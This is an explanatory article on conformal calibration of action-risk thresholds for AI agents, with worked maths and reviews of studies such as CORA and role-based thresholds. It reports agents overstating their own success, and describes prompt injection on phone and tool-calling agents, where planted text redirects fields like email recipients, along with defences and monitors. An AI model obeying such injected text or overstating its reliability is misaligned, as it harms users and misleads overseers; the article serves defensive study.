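# Local conformal calibration of action risk: nearest-neighbour thresholds and the limits of conditional coverage

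## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and what is the risk of an action?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning the scores of any predictive model into a set of possible outcomes. It limits how often the true outcome falls outside that set. The limit is distribution-free, meaning it holds for every data distribution, however poor the model. But it holds only on average over all cases, which may not be enough for a system that acts. If a software agent proposes to delete part of a database, its operator wants to know the risk of that deletion in that situation. Local conformal calibration is an attempt to address this by setting the cut-off for acting mainly from past cases that resemble the present one.

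### The risk of an action

Take the database agent. The *state*, x, is everything on record when the agent makes its proposal: the request, the tables, the log of earlier steps. The *action*, a, is the command it proposes to run. Harm is a yes-or-no outcome, H. It equals 1 if running the command causes harm, on a definition that the operator settles beforehand (the loss of a record that somebody needs within thirty days, say), and 0 if not. The *action-conditional risk* is then

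r(x, a) = P(H = 1 | state x, action a).

An operator who knew r(x, a) could simply run the command when that number was below some tolerable level and otherwise *defer*, which means passing the case to a person or a safe fallback without running the command.

We do not observe r(x, a) directly. Each past case shows only whether harm occurred, and a state as detailed as a database log rarely occurs twice. The risk also depends on what the state records. Suppose half the tables have a backup, but the log does not mention backups. Deleting a table with a backup then has the same r(x, a) as deleting one without, even though the first deletion is harmless and the second is disastrous. Adding a backup column to the log would change r(x, a) without changing anything in the database.

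A system has a model's score, which is easy to mistake for a probability when it lies between 0 and 1. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain that a neural-network classifier's outputs for the possible answers add up to 1 and are meant to estimate conditional probabilities, but overfitting can make them arbitrarily inaccurate.

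Language models that state their confidence outright do no better by default. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models that were current at the start of 2026 judge finished patches for 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex put the average chance of success at 73%, and 35% of the patches worked. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, for Claude Opus 4.5 61% and 27%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports the same overconfidence in models that had to decide whether to attempt tasks where failure is costly, although these models did tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones better than chance. (All of this concerns task success. An agent can fail harmlessly and succeed harmfully, so success rates are only a stand-in for r(x, a).)

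Rescaling the score fixes its calibration only on average. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a simple correction curve to the GPT model's estimates, the typical gap between stated confidence and observed success rate fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the original estimates had ranked a working patch above a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and an increasing curve doesn't change the ranking. Similarly, if 35% of tasks succeed, a forecaster who answers "35%" to every task is well calibrated on average but gives no information about which tasks are more likely to succeed.

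Training can do more than rescaling. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trains an agent to state, at every step, the probability that the whole task will succeed given the history so far. This target is close in form to r(x, a), and a controller can use the stated probability to let the next action through, abstain or hand over to a human. Training against real outcomes cut the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was still poor at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task, which is closer to what a decision about a single action requires.

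### How split conformal prediction sets a threshold

Conformal prediction leaves the score as it is. It uses the score only to put cases in order, and gets its error rate by counting. The commonest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows. (Here x stands for the whole input, which for the database agent is the state together with the proposed command, and y for an outcome.)

1. Train a model on one part of the data, then freeze it.
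2. Choose a *nonconformity score* s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse outcome y fits the model's prediction for x. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
3. Compute the score of each case in the *calibration set*: n held-out past cases with known outcomes, none of which the model saw in training. Call these scores S₁, …, Sₙ.
4. Pick an *error level* α, the tolerated error rate. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the *threshold* q, where the brackets mean rounding up. If that position is beyond n, set q to infinity.
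5. For a new case, form the *prediction set* C(x) of all outcomes y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose the database agent has 19 calibration cases and α is 0.1. Then (1 − α)(n + 1) = 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Suppose that score is 0.62. If the model gives a new proposal a risk score of 0.12, the outcome "harm" has a nonconformity score of 0.88, which is above the threshold, so the prediction set excludes it. "No harm" has a score of 0.12 and is included. At a risk score of 0.45, "harm" scores 0.55 and "no harm" scores 0.45, so the set includes both, which indicates that the model can't distinguish between them. At a risk score of 0.70, the set includes only "harm".

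The calibration data must be held out from training because a model usually fits its training cases better than new ones. Scores computed on the training cases would be too small, and so would the threshold. For the same reason, the operator cannot use the calibration set to choose between two models and then calibrate the chosen one on the same cases. The proof below requires a score function that was fixed before the calibration set is used.

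### Why the coverage guarantee holds

The guarantee assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally likely in any order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines this formally as a joint distribution that stays the same under every permutation of the sequence. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable variables can be dependent, as in the book's example of two 0-or-1 variables that disagree three times out of four, with the two ways of disagreeing equally likely. Swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Exchangeability fails if users start sending different requests after calibration, or if an engineer hand-picks instructive cases for the calibration set.

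Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new case *at its true outcome*, which we can't compute until we observe that outcome. The score function was fixed beforehand and the cases are exchangeable, so the n + 1 scores are also exchangeable. If there are no ties, the rank of Sₙ₊₁ among them is equally likely to be 1, 2, …, n + 1.

Let k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, and take k to be at most n (otherwise the threshold is infinite and the set contains everything). The prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when the rank of Sₙ₊₁ is k or less. If its rank is at most k, then at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, and the k-th smallest is above it. If its rank is k + 1 or more, at least k calibration scores lie below it, the k-th smallest among them. So the probability of coverage is

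k / (n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example this is 18/20, exactly 90%. Without ties, coverage can exceed the target by at most 1/(n + 1), and ties can only increase coverage.

The "+ 1" counts the new case, whose score is ranked with the calibration scores. With 20 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the plain 90th percentile is the 18th smallest score, which gives coverage of only 18/21, or 85.7%, so the correct threshold is the 19th smallest. A finite threshold requires at least nine calibration cases for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01.

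The proof does not depend on the model's quality, so the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, though the sets are then large and useless. Angelopoulos and Bates write that the usefulness of the sets comes from the score function, which incorporates almost everything one knows about the problem.

### Three averages inside one number

The result just proved is *marginal coverage*:

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α.

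The probability in the conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, new cases, and outcomes in those cases. Readers often take the 90% to be about only one of these. Stronger kinds of coverage hold some of them fixed.

| Kind of coverage | Held fixed | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | nothing | calibration sets, new cases, outcomes |
| Calibration-set-conditional | the calibration set | new cases, outcomes |
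| Conditional | the state and action | calibration sets, outcomes |
| Conditional on both | the calibration set, the state and action | outcomes |

Marginal coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, but an operator calibrates only once. In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2023) point out that marginal coverage would still be 90% if nine calibration sets in ten gave perfect coverage and the tenth gave none. They prove that something close to this can happen with full conformal prediction, a variant that avoids splitting the data by retraining the model for each candidate outcome.

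Coverage is much more predictable with split conformal prediction, provided the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Exchangeability alone is not enough. Let F(t) be the share of all cases with a score of at most t. Once the threshold q is fixed, coverage over future cases is F(q). If the scores have a continuous distribution, F turns each of them into a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Since q is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, coverage has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, which is Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

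For the database agent, true coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is the intended 0.9, but the spread is wide. About 42% of calibration sets give true coverage below 90%, and 8% give coverage below 80%. The middle 90% of the distribution runs from 0.77 to 0.98. The usual guarantee concerns only the mean. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) works through the same distribution for small calibration sets.

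Coverage varies less as the calibration set grows, but the variation shrinks slowly. When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, the variance of coverage is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so the standard deviation falls roughly as 1/√n. At n = 1,000, Angelopoulos and Bates find that coverage is typically between 0.88 and 0.92, and they recommend about that many calibration cases.

The operator can also ask for a *high-probability* guarantee, in which all but a fraction δ of calibration sets must keep the error rate within a stated limit. Bian and Barber quote a bound due to Vladimir Vovk, one of the method's inventors: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most α + √(log(1/δ) / 2n). With n = 1,000 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 13.4%. To lower the limit to α itself, the operator can run the method at a stricter level, but with few cases there may be no level strict enough.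 Even if the agent's operator used the largest of the 19 scores as the threshold, coverage would fall short of 90% for 13.5% of calibration sets (0.9¹⁹). It takes 22 cases to bring that below 10%. This makes a high-probability guarantee difficult for any method that computes a threshold from a few dozen neighbours.

Counting errors over finitely many cases in deployment adds further noise. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows that the number of test cases covered follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. With 19 calibration cases and 100 later proposals, this number has mean 90 and standard deviation about 7, compared with 3 if coverage were exactly 90% for every calibration set. A count of 80 is therefore not a sign of a programming error.

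Even with a perfect calibration set, coverage would still be an average over new cases. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%. If the prediction sets always cover the truth in group A and never in group B, coverage is 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who gives each patient a predicted range for the drop in blood pressure. At 95% marginal coverage, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for enough older patients.

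**Outcomes at one state.** *Conditional coverage* removes the average over cases and asks for

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ = x) ≥ 1 − α

at every x (strictly, at all x outside a set of probability zero). What remains random is the outcome at that x, along with the calibration set. Coverage for each of several large groups is weaker than this, because a group is itself an average over many different states. Conditional coverage is what the patient wants, and it is also what no method can guarantee in any useful form for continuous states without assumptions about the distribution.

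### From a prediction set to a decision

For a yes-or-no harm outcome, the natural rule is to act only if the prediction set excludes harm. With the score used above, the set excludes harm when 1 minus the risk score exceeds q. At q = 0.62, the agent runs commands with a risk score below 0.38 and defers on the rest.

When q is below 0.5, the prediction set can be empty. At q = 0.3, for example, a command with a risk score of 0.6 gives "harm" a nonconformity score of 0.4 and "no harm" a score of 0.6, and both exceed the threshold. An empty set excludes harm, so a rule that acts whenever the set excludes harm would run a command that is, by the model's score, more likely harmful than not. It is better to act only when the set is exactly {no harm}. The guarantee still holds, because this change only removes actions.

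What does the guarantee then amount to? If the agent acts and harm follows, the set has missed the true outcome, and that has probability at most α. Hence

P(the agent acts and harm follows) ≤ α.

This bound is valid but weaker than it looks, because it limits harmful actions as a share of all *proposals*. If the agent acts on one proposal in five, up to half of its actions could be harmful without breaking a 10% limit.

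The bound can also be uninformative when harm is rare. Suppose 3% of proposals are harmful and the model has learned nothing, so it gives every proposal a risk score of 0.03. With a large calibration set, nearly all the scores are 0.03, and so is the threshold. The label "harm" has a score of 0.97, so the prediction set always excludes it and the agent runs every proposal. Coverage is still 97%, comfortably above target. For the bound to be informative, α must be well below the base rate of harm, which requires a larger calibration set.

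One remedy is to calibrate on harmful cases alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the general method as *label-conditional coverage*, meaning coverage within each class of true outcome. The operator computes the threshold for "harm" from past proposals that did turn out harmful, and the rank argument, applied within that class, gives

P(the agent acts | the proposal is harmful) ≤ α.

With the know-nothing model, every harmful case has a score of 0.97, the threshold is 0.97, harm never leaves the set, and the agent never acts. That is the right behaviour for a system with no information. The price is that only harmful cases count towards the sample size. At α = 0.1 the operator needs at least nine of them, and operators of reasonably safe systems may not have nine. (Where harms differ in size, conformal risk control extends the argument from a yes-or-no outcome to the expected value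 of a bounded loss.)

Neither bound limits r(x, a). Conditional coverage would come closer, and how close depends on the averages again. Fix the calibration set, the state and the action, and suppose the prediction set is {no harm}. The only way for it to miss is for harm to occur, which has probability r(x, a). So coverage of at least 1 − α, conditional on both the calibration set and the state and action, would mean r(x, a) ≤ α wherever the agent acts. That is the bound the operator was after. If coverage is conditional on the state and action but still averages over calibration sets, what follows is only

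r(x, a) × P(the calibration set leads the agent to act at (x, a)) ≤ α.

With α = 0.1, a command that causes harm half the time could then still go ahead under one in five calibration sets. The operator has collected only one set and cannot tell from the bound whether it is one that lets the command go ahead.

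## How is one threshold set for all states, and whom can it fail?

An operator who only has to decide whether to act doesn't need the prediction set. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended conformal prediction from coverage to the expected value of a bounded loss that changes in only one direction as the threshold rises. The operator can use harm as the loss and set a single threshold τ on the model's risk score. The agent acts on any proposal that scores below τ and defers on the rest.

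At threshold τ, a calibration case has loss L(τ) = 1 if its score is below τ and the action is harmful, and 0 otherwise. (The operator therefore needs a harm label for every calibration case, including those on which the agent would have deferred. Such labels have to come from a sandbox or from people who judge the proposed action.) The rule is to take the largest τ for which

(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

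For the database agent, with 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the losses can total at most 1. Suppose three of the 19 commands were harmful, with risk scores of 0.35, 0.58 and 0.81. Then τ is 0.58, because any higher threshold would let two harmful commands through. The prediction set allowed action only below 0.38, because a harmless command with a high score also counted as an error.

### Why the rule adds 1

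The added 1 stands for the new case, whose loss is not yet known. Suppose an operator did know it and chose τ* as the largest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. τ* doesn't depend on the order of the cases, and by exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at τ* is at most α.

The real operator uses the worst possible loss, 1, for the new case. This cannot make the sum smaller, so the resulting threshold is no higher than τ*. A lower threshold never adds harmful actions, so the expected loss is again at most α. As with marginal coverage, the expectation averages over calibration sets as well as new cases.

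As with prediction sets, leaving out the 1 can raise the chance of a harmful action above α. With 20 calibration cases and α = 0.1, it can again reach 3/21, or 14.3%.

The same proof covers any loss between 0 and 1. In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a model marked polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of the polyp that the model missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

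The proof depends on the step from τ* down to the lower threshold, which fails if lowering the threshold can raise the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct such losses for which the rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) drops the requirement that lowering the threshold never raises the loss and requires stability instead. Stability means, roughly, that the chosen threshold performs about as well as one chosen with the new case included.

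### CORA, a safeguard for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents that operate a phone. At each step, a base agent looks at the screen and proposes a tap, a swipe or some typing. A second model, the Guardian, scores the risk of the proposed action between 0 and 1, using the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. Because the score depends on the action as well as the screen, "Cancel" and "Confirm Transfer" in the same window can get different scores. Conformal risk control sets the threshold.

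CORA lets steps below the threshold run and sends the others to a third model, the Diagnostician, which aborts the step, asks the user to confirm it, or sends the agent back to reconsider. CORA also freezes the user's goal at the start and treats any text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction. This rule, called Goal-Lock, defends against prompt injection, in which somebody plants text on the screen to redirect the agent.

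Feng and colleagues tested the parts on 1,075 held-out steps with a target of 5%. Calibration gave a threshold of 0.952. The agent executed 90% of the steps, and 2.42% of all steps were both executed and harmful. Without Goal-Lock, the threshold had to fall to 0.378, and 4.19% of steps were still both executed and harmful.

So CORA met its target here. But another experiment in the same paper, which compared the Diagnostician with a simple set of rules, gives a different figure for what looks like the same configuration. At the same threshold of 0.952, executed harm with the Diagnostician was 5.67%, over the limit, and the agent executed 93.3% of the steps. That is 36 more executed steps than before and 35 more harmful ones. Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference. Most likely, this experiment counted steps that the Guardian had stopped and the Diagnostician then released, and nearly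 all of those were harmful. If so, the guarantee covers only the steps that pass the threshold, and an operator who lets a later component release other steps has to include those releases in the loss before calibrating.

The main test used a new benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 risky tasks in 29 apps and 150 harmless ones. On the risky tasks, CORA executed harmful steps 4.37% of the time, measured over all steps, compared with 3.58% for the base agent alone. But CORA executed far more of the steps (80% against 44%), and a smaller share of its executed steps were harmful (5.3% against 6.4%).

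I would not lean on these comparisons.

The definitions in the paper's appendix imply that the harmful share of executed steps can't be lower than the harmful share of all steps, yet the reported figures for GPT-5 are 0.34% and 0.40%, so at least one doesn't follow its definition. The harm labels also lean towards leniency, because the automated judge is instructed to answer "no" on two of the three kinds of risky task when there is little evidence. People wrote the Phone-Harm tasks independently of the calibration data, so there is no reason to expect exchangeability to hold there, and the result is an ordinary test that the guarantee doesn't cover.

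### Three quantities called risk

Feng and colleagues write that a user who sets α = 0.01 ensures that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, on average. Their rule instead bounds harmful executed steps as a share of all *proposed* steps. Researchers use "risk" for both quantities and for a third. The table shows how much the three can differ. Each controller receives the same 1,000 proposals, of which 100 would cause harm.

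| Controller | Actions taken | Harmful actions | P(acted and harmful) | P(harmful given acted) | P(acted given harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 4% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 900 | 36 | 3.6% | 4% | 36% |
| C | 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 10% | 5% |

All three controllers meet a 5% target for P(acted and harmful), including A, even though two in five of its actions are harmful. This probability is always the smallest of the three because it equals P(harmful given acted) times the share of proposals acted on, and also P(acted given harmful) times the base rate of harm. A limit on either of the other two therefore also limits P(acted and harmful), but the reverse doesn't hold.

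With the loss above, conformal risk control, and therefore CORA, bounds **P(acted and harmful)**. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call this marginal deployment risk and recommend it where there is a fixed limit on total harm. At α = 1%, an operator with 1,000 proposals a day can expect at most ten harmful actions daily, whether the agent acts on 20 of the proposals or 900.

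**P(acted given harmful)** is the miss rate, and calibrating on harmful cases alone controls it. Warning systems for robots often use this method. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, have a person stop a simulated drone whenever its flight looks unsafe, and calibrate an alarm to miss at most a chosen share of future unsafe flights. When *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) replaced the safety score with random noise, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the alarm went off in 90% to 95% of safe situations.

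**P(harmful given acted)** is probably what most people mean by the risk of letting an agent act, and it is the hardest to bound. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that it is a ratio with a random denominator. It also doesn't always rise with the threshold. If an agent takes ten actions and one is harmful, the rate is 10%. If a higher threshold adds 90 actions, three of them harmful, the rate falls to 4%. The proof of conformal risk control therefore doesn't apply.

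*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for this third quantity, the error rate among accepted cases. The rule picks the largest threshold at which the number of errors among accepted calibration cases, plus one, is at most α times the number accepted. At α = 5%, the threshold must accept at least 20 cases if none is an error, or at least 40 if one is. On a question-answering test with a 5% target, an average of 4.97% of one model's accepted answers were wrong across 500 random splits.

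Wang and colleagues state the bound as a theorem that needs only exchangeability, but exchangeability isn't enough. Suppose every action has a 6% chance of harm, whatever its score. Some calibration sets will by luck contain few harmful cases, and the rule will then let the agent act. The chance of harm is unchanged, so P(harmful given acted) is 6%, above the 5% target. The bound fails in the same way for every rule that would act after a lucky enough calibration set. The practical damage is limited because a large excess requires a very lucky calibration set. If half of all actions were harmful, the probability of 20 calibration cases in a row without harm would be about one in a million.

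Weaker versions of the bound are possible. Bai and Jin control the average harm per action over a batch of proposals and count a batch with no actions as zero. In the 6% example, enough empty batches bring that average below 5%. Alternatively, the operator can ask for a high-probability guarantee on P(harmful given acted).

### How the average hides failure

All three quantities are averages over states. Suppose that 95% of an agent's proposals carry a 1% risk of harm, while the other 5%, say those that touch billing records, carry a risk of 80%. If the agent acts on everything, the overall rate of harm is

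0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0495,

which meets a 5% target. About four in five of the harmful actions then fall on the billing records.

A better model would not prevent this. Conformal risk control selects the largest threshold within the budget, and with a large enough calibration set that threshold lets every proposal through, even if the risk scores separate the two groups perfectly. Limiting P(harmful given acted) wouldn't help either, because it is also 4.95%. The miss rate does reveal the problem, since it is 100%, but it is also an average, so the misses behind a 5% miss rate could all be one kind of harm. The overall harm rate also depends on the mix of proposals. If billing proposals grow from 5% to 10% of the total, it rises to 8.9%, although no single proposal has become riskier.

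Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, describe the same failure in agents that call software tools. When an agent sends an email, text from a web page may legitimately influence the body field, but it should never set the recipient field. They sort fields into roles, including *target* (a recipient or an account), *credential*, *command* and *content*. They count a violation when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intent and the safeguard lets the field through.

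If a role makes up a share p of all fields, an overall limit of α permits a violation rate of up to α/p within that role. Target fields were about 12% of all fields in the data, so a 1% overall limit permits violations in roughly 8% of them. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, a single threshold with a 10% limit kept overall violations at 2.9% but let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

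### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest repair is to divide the cases into groups and run conformal risk control separately in each. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable within a group, the proof applies there unchanged and gives

P(acted and harmful | group) ≤ α.

In the billing example, the agent could no longer offset harm to billing records with safe actions elsewhere. The overall bound would also still hold if the mix of groups changed, as long as the cases within each group stayed the same. The operator has to define the groups without looking at the calibration outcomes, because drawing a boundary around the harmful cases after seeing those outcomes would make the remaining group look safer than it is.

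Rahman and colleagues do this with roles as groups. Across six language models on AgentDojo, a second prompt-injection benchmark, violations in target fields fell to between 0.0% and 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. They also tested single thresholds aimed at the same limit, with four ways of weighting the fields. These either let violations exceed the limit for some models, by up to 20 percentage points, or left the agent hardly able to work.

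With no defence, the agents completed 35% of their tasks and 40% of attacks succeeded. With a threshold for each role, no attack succeeded, but the safeguard blocked or changed 31% of harmless fields. Task success fell to 10% when the safeguard rejected suspicious calls, and to 25% when it restored the suspicious fields to trusted values. Rahman and colleagues estimated these figures from recorded runs, so an agent had no chance to replan after a rejection. Most of the gain came from grouping thresholds by role. When they applied the same thresholds to new attacks and models, fixed thresholds for each role did as well as conformal ones, and calibration made a difference only after they recalibrated on the new data.

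Setting a separate threshold for each group also requires more data. At α = 1%, every group needs at least 99 calibration cases, and the agent is not allowed to act in a group with fewer. If billing proposals are 5% of the total, the operator has to label about 1,980 proposals to collect 99 billing cases. With exactly 99, the threshold is the lowest score of any harmful case in the group, so a single harmful case with a very low score can stop the agent from acting there almost entirely. A high-probability guarantee at δ = 5% raises the minimum to 299 cases per group.

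In the experiments of Rahman and colleagues, credentials had too few calibration fields for their own 1% limit, with between 0 and 22 per model and split. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, which made a large enough group. They observed no credential violations, but the guarantee applies only to the pool as a whole. Credentials are again a small minority there, so the average could hide their failures.

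Groups may also overlap, as when a proposal concerns both billing and a new customer. Guarantees for overlapping groups or for whole classes of functions need other methods. A threshold for each group of states also does not give a guarantee for each action the agent chooses.

### Sharing data through a hierarchy

When groups are arranged in a hierarchy, a small group can fall back on the larger group that contains it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges questions in a tree, with all questions at the root, subject areas below it and difficulty levels at the bottom. A language model either answers a question or abstains, and the aim is to keep the error rate among *answered* questions below 10%, a bound of the P(harmful given acted) kind.

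Each group in the tree gets its own threshold if it has enough data. For a new question, the method tries the most specific group first. If that group has no valid threshold, or its threshold rejects the question, the method moves up to the next larger group. The model abstains if no group on the path accepts the question. A parent group therefore receives only questions that its subgroups did not accept. These tend to be harder than average, so Salem and colleagues calibrate each parent on such questions. They also divide the permitted failure probability δ by the number of groups so that all the bounds can hold at once. With five groups and δ = 5%, this raises the smallest usable set of error-free answers from 29 to 44.

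Their clearest evidence is for separate thresholds in general. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The error rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, exceeded 10% in 47% of trials with a single threshold, but in none with a separate threshold for each level of difficulty. Part of the effect came from defining difficulty by the same score as the threshold. When a different model's scores defined difficulty, the error rate exceeded 10% in 31% of trials with a single threshold and 2% with separate ones.

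In 500 trials without such a shift, the full hierarchy had no violations for Qwen3-4B, while the single threshold had violations in 11% of trials. The hierarchy answered 48% of questions, compared with 85% for the single threshold, and its error rate on those answers was 1.8%, far below the permitted 10%. Some of the single threshold's violations may be due to how the threshold is chosen or to noise from the finite test sets. The method picks the largest acceptable threshold from 100 candidates without correcting for the search, which is risky for a quantity that doesn't rise steadily with the threshold.

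The fallback also changes which questions the guarantee covers. When a hard question fails the threshold for hard questions but passes the one for all questions, any error on it counts at the root, together with errors on the leftovers from every other group. The 10% bound applies to this mixture as a whole, so the model can be wrong on more than 10% of the hard questions it answers this way, provided that its error rate on the easier leftovers is low enough to compensate.

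## Why can no method promise coverage at every state without assumptions?

With a separate threshold for each group, coverage is averaged over each group instead of over all cases. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at every state for every data distribution. An operator therefore cannot get a useful method with this guarantee by shrinking the groups until each contains a single state.

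The impossibility result applies to continuous states, meaning that no single state has a positive probability of occurring. Suppose the outcome is a number, such as the cost of a command in dollars, and a method promises conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for any distribution. Then, even with a better model or a larger calibration set, its prediction set at almost every state has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α, so the expected length is also infinite.

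### A danger too rare to show up in the data

The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues has a short proof. Let P be the true distribution, and fix a state x and any outcome y, however implausible. Under a second distribution P′, a case comes from P with probability 1 − ε and is the pair (x, y) with probability ε.

1. Under P′, a case in state x has outcome y for certain, because P on its own has probability zero of producing exactly that state.
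2. The promise holds for every distribution, including P′. So if the calibration cases come from P′, the prediction set at x contains y with probability at least 1 − α.
3. Among n calibration cases from P′, the chance of finding even one planted pair is at most nε. Without a planted pair, the cases are just n draws from P. So if the calibration cases come from P, the set at x contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
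4. This is true for every ε above zero, so the probability is at least 1 − α.

With 1,000 calibration cases and ε equal to one in a billion, the chance that the planted pair appears among them is at most one in a million.

Since y was arbitrary, the set contains *each* possible outcome with probability at least 1 − α. On average, then, it misses at most a share α of any interval of outcomes of length a + b. If the set's total length is at most a, it must miss at least b of that interval. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most α(a + b)/b, which falls to α as b grows. So for any length a, the set is longer than a with probability at least 1 − α, and its length is therefore infinite with at least that probability.

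Vovk's proof changes the outcomes throughout a small region of states, so it doesn't need planted pairs, which real data may not contain. Suppose every command on a table between 4.1700 and 4.1701 gigabytes destroys records somebody needs, and one proposal in 100,000 concerns such a table. A calibration set of 1,000 cases then has a 99% chance of containing no such proposal. Harmless commands on tables of 4.16 and 4.18 gigabytes are no evidence against the danger unless we assume that similar tables carry similar risks.

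The proof also rules out a method that gives short intervals when the distribution is well behaved and infinite ones only when it is strange. However well behaved P is, its calibration data will still look the same as data from P′.

States in a database log are recorded digitally, so they are not strictly continuous, but this makes little difference. If a state has probability p and there are n calibration cases, one can change the outcomes at that state alone, and the bound of 1 − α weakens by at most np. For a state that occurs once in a million proposals, with 1,000 calibration cases, the bound weakens by at most 0.1 percentage points. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite a 2024 extension by Duchi and co-authors to nearly continuous distributions of this kind.

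### The version for acting and deferring

When the outcome is either harm or no harm, there are no intervals to become infinite. Instead, by Vovk's theorem for a finite list of outcomes, the prediction set includes each outcome with probability at least 1 − α. The agent acts only when the set excludes harm, so at almost any state it acts with probability at most α.

The same limit follows without prediction sets. As noted earlier, conditional coverage averaged over calibration sets only guarantees that r(x, a) times the probability of acting at (x, a) is at most α. Suppose a rule satisfies this for every distribution. If we add a harmful case at (x, a) with probability ε, the risk there becomes 1, so the probability of acting there is at most α. Removing the added case changes that probability by at most nε, which can be made arbitrarily small. The probability of acting is therefore also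 at most α under the original distribution, even if the original risk was zero.

At α = 5%, a rule with this guarantee lets an agent run at most 5% of its proposals on average, even if all its commands are harmless and the calibration data contain a million harmless cases. Permitting one proposal in twenty at random, regardless of content, would also satisfy the guarantee, since r(x, a) × 0.05 can never exceed 0.05.

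The operator wanted the stronger bound r(x, a) ≤ α wherever the agent acts, given the one calibration set at hand. The same argument shows that if this bound must hold for every distribution, the agent acts at any given state with probability zero. If the bound may fail for 5% of calibration sets, the agent acts there with probability at most 5%, and raising α to 50% would not change that limit.

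This difference also explains a discrepancy between the two original papers. In Lei and Wasserman's lemma, the intervals near any given state are unboundedly long with probability 1, whereas Vovk's result gives probability 1 − α. Lei and Wasserman's proof uses coverage for each calibration set separately. When coverage averages over calibration sets, Vovk's figure is correct. Vovk points out that it can't be raised, because a method that returns all outcomes with probability 1 − α, and the empty set otherwise, has conditional coverage.

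A local threshold can still have close to the right coverage at every state in a particular application, but the theorem rules out any useful method that guarantees such coverage for every distribution.

### Coverage for every large group

The planted danger in these proofs is extremely rare, so disregarding rare groups might solve the problem. Barber and colleagues study a guarantee of coverage of at least 1 − α in every group of states whose total probability is at least δ. (Earlier, δ was the share of calibration sets that may fail.) With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, a doctor's predictions would have to be right at least 95% of the time in every subgroup that makes up a tenth of the patients or more. The guarantee is marginal coverage when δ = 1, and conditional coverage if it holds for every δ above zero.

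An easy way to get this guarantee is to run ordinary conformal prediction at the stricter error level αδ. In the example, that is 0.005, or 99.5% coverage instead of 95%. Even if all the errors fall on one group that makes up 10% of the population, the error rate in that group is 0.5%/10%, or 5%.

The table shows the price at α = 0.05 when the model's errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread at every state.

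| Smallest group size δ | Coverage needed overall | Half-length of the interval, in standard deviations | Fewest calibration cases for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (marginal coverage) | 95% | 1.96 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 2.81 | 199 |
| 0.01 | 99.95% | 3.48 | 1,999 |
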